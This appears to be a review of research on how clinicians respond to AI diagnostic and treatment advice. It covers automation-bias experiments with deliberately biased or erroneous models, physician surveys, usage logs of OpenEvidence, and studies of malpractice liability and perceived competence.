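In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

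Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

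Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Source of the predictions | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points from 73.0% when they saw the biased predictions, a net loss of about 15% of the answers they would have got right alone. The share of right answers they lost may be higher, because some clinicians may have corrected a mistake after seeing a biased prediction.

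The heat maps could have exposed the bias, because for patients over 80 they highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. They reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means before it can help them.

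These results show lost accuracy, but not how often clinicians adopted a wrong prediction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, more directly reports a frequency of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form", and describes the resulting errors as unlikely to occur without the AI's input. Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to make automation bias worse. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. Because there were few cases, the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.

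### Physicians with training in AI

Clinicians might resist wrong advice better if they knew how AI systems fail. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

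The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. A randomly chosen half had access to accurate recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A careful reader could have noticed both problems from the case description.

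| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 points on the other three. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those participants, their accuracy on the three cases with errors fell by about 41 points.

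But over-reliance doesn't explain the whole 29-point fall in accuracy. The trial had no group working without AI, so it compared wrong advice with right advice. Physicians who spotted wrong advice and ignored it still missed the help that the other group received. If, for example, physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly, about half of the gap would be due to missing that help and the rest to harm from the wrong advice.

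The trial also can't show whether the AI training course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Bihorac points out. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the training made no difference to automation bias, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

The physicians in these two experiments did not learn whether their diagnoses were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two other experiments in which participants saw the outcome of every decision. They recruited 105 and 118 people online who said they worked as doctors.

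Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug, and learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

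| Experiment and AI's label | Patients given the drug | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 70% | 20% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 56% | 70% | 20% | 51 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 70% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 37% | 70% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, treated patients in the two groups recovered equally often, so physicians could have discovered the AI's mistake by comparing them. In the second, physicians could also have compared treated patients with untreated ones and learned that the drug did nothing. But on average they concluded that the drug worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive.

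The first mistake is easy to make because the physicians' own decisions made the classification seem correct. On average, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 others. The difference arose only because physicians trusted the label and gave the second group the drug less often.

In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did, so the total number of recoveries was not evidence that the AI was right. But the average physician in the "highly sensitive" group saw about 16 treated patients recover, compared with eight in the other group. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how well a treatment works when they use it often and patients often recover.

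Some of the physicians' conclusions were more reasonable than they look. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, a 14-percentage-point gap in recovery rates could easily arise by chance, so a physician who initially believed the AI had little reason to abandon that belief completely. Physicians may also have misunderstood the rating. In both experiments, their answers for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If they were rating how often treated patients recovered, they were nearly right about that group but not about the other.

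The researchers acknowledge that deferring to the AI could be sensible for physicians who know nothing about a disease. They did not tell participants whether the system had been validated, and participants may have assumed it had.

In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes towards AI nor how reliable they considered this system predicted how they gave out the drug. The mistakes may not be specific to AI, because members of the public made the same ones in an earlier version where the researchers did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based.

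### Treatment plans for sepsis

A doctor can also respond to a poor treatment plan by changing part of it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 228 US critical care physicians. They used a model's own recommendations, rather than planted errors, in cases where the model was likely to perform badly.

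The model recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It finds 100 similar past patients and picks the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Using records of 6,928 other patients, the researchers estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The recommendations may have been worse for these patients, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

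The researchers selected six complex cases. Each physician saw four to six of them, including one without AI advice, and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each case. Five experienced intensive care doctors had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers called the highest-rated plan or plans for each case optimal.

Each physician was randomly assigned one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended plan, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The table compares how often physicians chose an optimal plan with how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

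| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended plan did much better than the plan itself, partly because they often ignored it, and physicians without AI also beat it. Those who saw the plan reached 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They did choose significantly better plans than physicians who saw options to avoid.

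#### Influence on plans the AI did not name

Physicians who saw AI advice chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. The adoption rate alone would show little of this influence. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which suggests some over-reliance.

The advice also affected how often physicians chose an adjacent plan, one that matches the AI's plan on either fluids or vasopressors and is one step away on the other. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but add a vasopressor.

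| AI's recommendation | Chose an adjacent plan without AI | Chose an adjacent plan with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| All cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |

The overall rate at which physicians chose a plan adjacent to the recommended one hardly changed because two opposite shifts cancelled out. Fewer physicians chose an adjacent plan when the recommendation was good, and more seem to have done so when it was poor, although that increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

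One patient had sepsis from a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw an AI-recommended plan for her were 24 percentage points more likely than those without AI to choose to start a vasopressor only under a certain condition, such as no response to fluids. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because it did not consider conditional treatments.

Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians reconsidered the patient when the AI disagreed with them, and then moved only part of the way towards its advice. Some physicians' comments support this. One wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

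The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on only six cases. The averages imply that the recommended plan was good in about two of them and poor in four. Clinicians' apparent skill at adapting poor advice could therefore depend on which treatment happened to be best in a few cases.

The other two kinds of advice more clearly worsened physicians' choices. When the AI suggested poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without AI. When the AI wrongly advised physicians to avoid good plans, the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Following advice to avoid a plan means choosing something else, so researchers who counted matches with the plans on the screen would miss this kind of over-reliance.

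The result was unexpected, because the researchers thought less directive advice would leave physicians more room for their own judgement. Physicians' comments suggest that the lists took effort to interpret. Some were confused when the AI offered conflicting options, and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

### Are the errors realistic?

Most of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would knowingly accept.

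| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased predictions in 3 of 6 cases with AI | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Planted |
| Mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones | Planted |
| Khanna and colleagues | 27% of cases | GPT-4o's own |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | About 68% of recommended plans not optimal | The model's own, in difficult cases |

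Current systems have no single error rate to compare with the planted ones. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models, in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote. That figure can't be compared directly with the planted rates, because an unsupported statement can be true, and a diagnosis can be correct even if some of the reasoning behind it is wrong. The 27% for GPT-4o is a rate of wrong answers, but that model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on written cases.

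The error rate determines whether an AI helps overall. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians without heat maps gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. Clinicians would therefore lose about four points on average if half of all predictions were biased, break even if one in five were, and gain about two points if one in twenty were.

This calculation assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow a wrong prediction whether the AI errs rarely or often. But they may check an AI less carefully if it has nearly always been right, so a more accurate AI could cause fewer mistakes in total even though clinicians follow a larger share of its errors. If so, experiments in which the AI errs often would underestimate how readily clinicians accept a rare error.

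An AI's error rate can also change while clinicians are using it. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Giving their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

Whether clinicians follow wrong advice also depends on the kind of error. The woman with drooping eyelids had a test result that pointed to the right diagnosis, so physicians could have caught the AI's mistake without outside help. A mistake is much harder to check when the AI cites real studies accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from them. According to Ashoo, a September 2026 study found that junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Clinicians who miss a false statement may not act on it, but they have little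 reason to reject the advice.

Clinicians have also been misled by errors that researchers did not plant, including some by much simpler systems. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

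## What do doctors report and do in everyday practice?

Most US physicians now say that AI helps them care for patients, and hundreds of thousands of clinicians consult it every month, but these figures don't measure how often it changes a decision. A doctor can trust a tool but never open it, read its advice and reject it, or make the choice it recommended without having seen the recommendation. Doctors may also follow or ignore AI for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as fear of a lawsuit or of looking incompetent. Researchers have mostly studied these reasons by asking people to judge fictional doctors rather than by observing real ones.

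### What doctors say about AI

In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians. About 76% said AI tools gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. The question covered all AI tools, so a doctor who likes software that writes visit notes could say yes without ever having used AI to help diagnose a patient.

In the survey, 72% of physicians said they used at least one of 17 listed AI applications, nearly double the 38% in 2023, although a slightly longer list of applications may account for some of the rise. The best-known figure, 81%, overstates use because it also counts the 9% who weren't sure which applications their practice offered. The full report calls this total "awareness or use", but the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), describes all 81% as using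 AI and compares them with the 38%. Physicians could not answer "unsure" in 2023, so 72% is the fairer comparison.

Much of this use involves no advice about a particular patient. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% of physicians said they used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Questions about a single tool measure trust in its advice more directly. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 of at most 86 eligible staff, including doctors, nurses and students, at two Danish emergency departments where software marks suspected fractures on X-rays with a red box. Of the 56, 38 agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the software to detect fractures correctly. Although 38 respondents read X-rays daily, only 17 used the software daily, so at least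 21 of the daily readers did not.

When staff explained why they sometimes didn't use the software, more cited the wait for a result (21) than a lack of trust in its output (14), and five cited confidence in their own diagnosis. The result took about eight minutes to appear, and anyone who already had the image open had to close and reopen it. By then, staff might have treated the patient or asked a senior colleague.

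Nearly all staff (54) also felt more confident when the software marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it marked nothing. This surprised the researchers, because developers usually design such software to miss as few fractures as possible, even if that means more false alarms, so a blank result should be safer to believe than a marked one. Perhaps staff trust a marked fracture more because they can check it by looking inside the red box, whereas checking a blank result means searching the whole image again.

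Hospital records give some indication of whether the software changed treatment. On weekdays, an orthopaedic doctor and an imaging specialist review the emergency departments' X-rays and correct mistakes. If the software had helped staff catch more fractures the first time, fewer patients should have needed a change of treatment after this review. Jul and colleagues found no significant difference between February 2023, before the software arrived, and February 2024 and 2025 (p = 0.71). The records don't show when staff looked at the software's result, so the software may have added little, or too few people may have used it.

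### Who opens an AI tool, and for what?

Usage logs are better evidence of what physicians use than their own reports. In October 2026, researchers led by Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes about 270 million questions from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 90% of users return from one month to the next, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, so most are doing more than trying it out.

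Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that about 556,200 of the users were physicians, but that nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users, at about 2.5 times the level their share of the workforce would predict.

Early-career physicians are also among the most worried about losing their skills to AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 35% of physicians with under ten years in practice had this concern, compared with 21% of those with over 30 years. The survey and the logs cover different physicians, so the worried ones may not be the heavy users. But the concern has evidently not stopped early-career physicians as a group from using AI.

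A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Most experiments on whether clinicians follow AI advice involve diagnosis, which physicians ask about less often than treatment.

Nonalgorithmic reports that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine, perhaps partly because emergency doctors treat conditions from every other specialty. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar field has less knowledge to check the answer against, and may have no initial choice for the AI to contradict. Measures such as the disagreement switch rate would not apply to a doctor without an initial choice, even if the AI's answer determined the treatment.

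The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them. Three of them worked for OpenEvidence.

### Use that faded in an emergency department

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one of two parallel units had an AI tool available throughout. Because the tool was always available, the trial comes closer than logs from a voluntary platform to showing how often doctors had a question and didn't ask it. The tool, SHAKED, combined several language models to support clinical decisions. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

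The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that decline were steady, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, which Yesil attributes to tiredness during shifts. But tiredness within shifts cannot by itself explain this fall, because doctors start every shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the tool rarely gave them new information. Use also declined within shifts, which may reflect tiredness, but more patients may also be waiting by then. Doctors also remained selective, and the odds that they would open the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

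Counts of how often doctors accept an AI tool's advice exclude doctors who never open the tool, because they neither accept nor reject what it recommends. If doctors open a tool mainly when they are unsure, they will probably accept much of what they read, and researchers who count only those cases will overestimate how readily doctors would follow AI advice in general.

### When doctors' decisions match the AI's

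At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, an AI interviews patients by chat before they see a doctor by video. It asks roughly 25 questions, reads the patient's record, and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared these suggestions with 18 doctors' final decisions in 461 visits. They matched in 262 visits (56.8%).

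The 56.8% is an agreement rate rather than an adoption rate, because it could have been the same even if no doctor had read the AI's advice. Doctors had to scroll down to see the advice, and the researchers don't know how often they did. The patients had common problems, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms, for which doctors and an AI would often choose the same treatment independently. The figure therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which doctors read the advice and agreed with it, along with cases in which the advice played no part.

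The figure could also understate the AI's influence. The researchers counted a visit as a match only if the doctor and the AI agreed on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals. A doctor who took the AI's diagnosis and prescription but ordered one more test would count as disagreeing. Doctors also spoke to the patient after the AI had made its suggestions, so some departed from its advice because they had learned something new. To find out how much the advice mattered, the clinic could hide the suggestions in a random half of visits and record when doctors scroll down.

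Experienced physicians also rated the quality of the decisions. They rated the AI and the doctor equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8% and the doctor higher in 11.3%. The share of equal ratings is higher than the rate of matching decisions because two different decisions can be equally good. The figures imply that the decisions were rated equally good in at least a quarter of the visits where they differed.

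On these ratings, always following the AI would have improved more visits than it harmed. But the comparison favoured the AI in some respects, because the reviewers knew which decisions were the AI's and the study left out 133 visits in which the system was too unsure to give full advice. K Health, the company that developed the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing.

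### Access to GPT-4 without much benefit

An earlier randomised trial with written cases shows that doctors may gain little from having access to a capable tool. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses the physicians considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

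Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76.3%, compared with 73.7% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval −4.4 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

Some of the physicians may never have received good advice from GPT-4. The researchers pasted whole cases into it with a carefully designed prompt, whereas the physicians had no training in how to use it. A physician who asked it a narrow question, as one might ask a search engine, would have seen a much less useful answer. Physicians under-relied on GPT-4 only in cases where it gave them the right diagnosis and they wrote down a different one. The researchers kept the chat logs, so it should be possible to count these cases.

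### Would a jury blame a doctor who overruled the AI?

A doctor may accept advice they doubt because overruling it seems legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two fictional malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleed, and whether jurors learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

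| What jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% |

The last figure comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November news report on this research. In the other case, which involved a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

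In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 points when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, but fell by only about six when it had agreed. A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to act on every flag, since a false alarm may lead only to another scan. But jurors in both cases judged a missed abnormality, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed the patient with an unnecessary procedure.

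Radiologists may be able to protect themselves from blame without agreeing with the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI gave its result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked twice. However, a second look takes time, and many hospitals hope AI will save time.

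Treatment advice raises a different legal problem, because an AI may recommend something other than standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an experiment on this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than lay juries.

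All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

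| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The non-standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, presumably by mistake.)

All three groups rated a doctor higher when the AI supported the doctor's choice, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher for either dose. German physicians rated the doctor about 0.8 points higher for the non-standard dose, but their 0.2-point increase for the standard dose was not statistically significant. The German physicians therefore seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as a good excuse for departing from standard care.

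Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. The effects were modest, and the average rating was on the favourable side of the scale even for doctors who followed neither the AI's advice nor standard care.

Physicians care about liability. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven kinds of regulation that would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other kind. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended.

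These findings do not show that liability changes what doctors decide. The jurors were laypeople, and the German physicians judged a fictional colleague instead of choosing a dose themselves. Michael Bernstein, who led the jury research, worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, but he is predicting this from how jurors behaved.

### What colleagues and patients think

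Doctors may also avoid AI because using it makes them look less able. Yang and colleagues had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins rate a fictional physician's clinical skill. The rating was 5.93 out of 7 when the description didn't mention generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for deciding. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, at 4.30 on average.

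The experiment had no version in which the physician consulted a colleague or a textbook. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people seemed less competent when they asked for advice of any kind, so part of the penalty may be for needing help. The sample may also be unusual, because most of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the invited mailing list did not take part.

Patients' reactions seem milder. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, and one did not mention AI.

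| Rating out of 5 | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All these drops were statistically significant but small. Even AI for paperwork made the doctor seem less competent, so participants can't have been reacting only to the idea of a machine making medical decisions. A doctor who advertises using AI may also strike people as odd, and a patient who hears about it during a visit might react differently.

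Neither experiment measured whether doctors use AI less because of what others might think. In the American Medical Association survey, only 44% of physicians said that knowing other physicians who used a tool was important for adopting it, while 88% said the same of proof that it is safe and effective. But physicians may not recognise that they worry about their reputation, or may not want to admit it in a survey.

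Concern about reputation could affect whether doctors consult an AI tool, since those who fear looking incompetent have a reason not to open it. Concern about liability could affect whether they follow its advice. Once a hospital runs the AI on every scan and stores its findings, doctors no longer choose whether to consult it, and those who fear a lawsuit have a reason to go along with whatever it flags. Researchers could test both effects on real decisions by giving doctors the same cases and advice, and randomly varying whether they expect colleagues to see that they consulted the AI and whether its output will stay in the patient's record.
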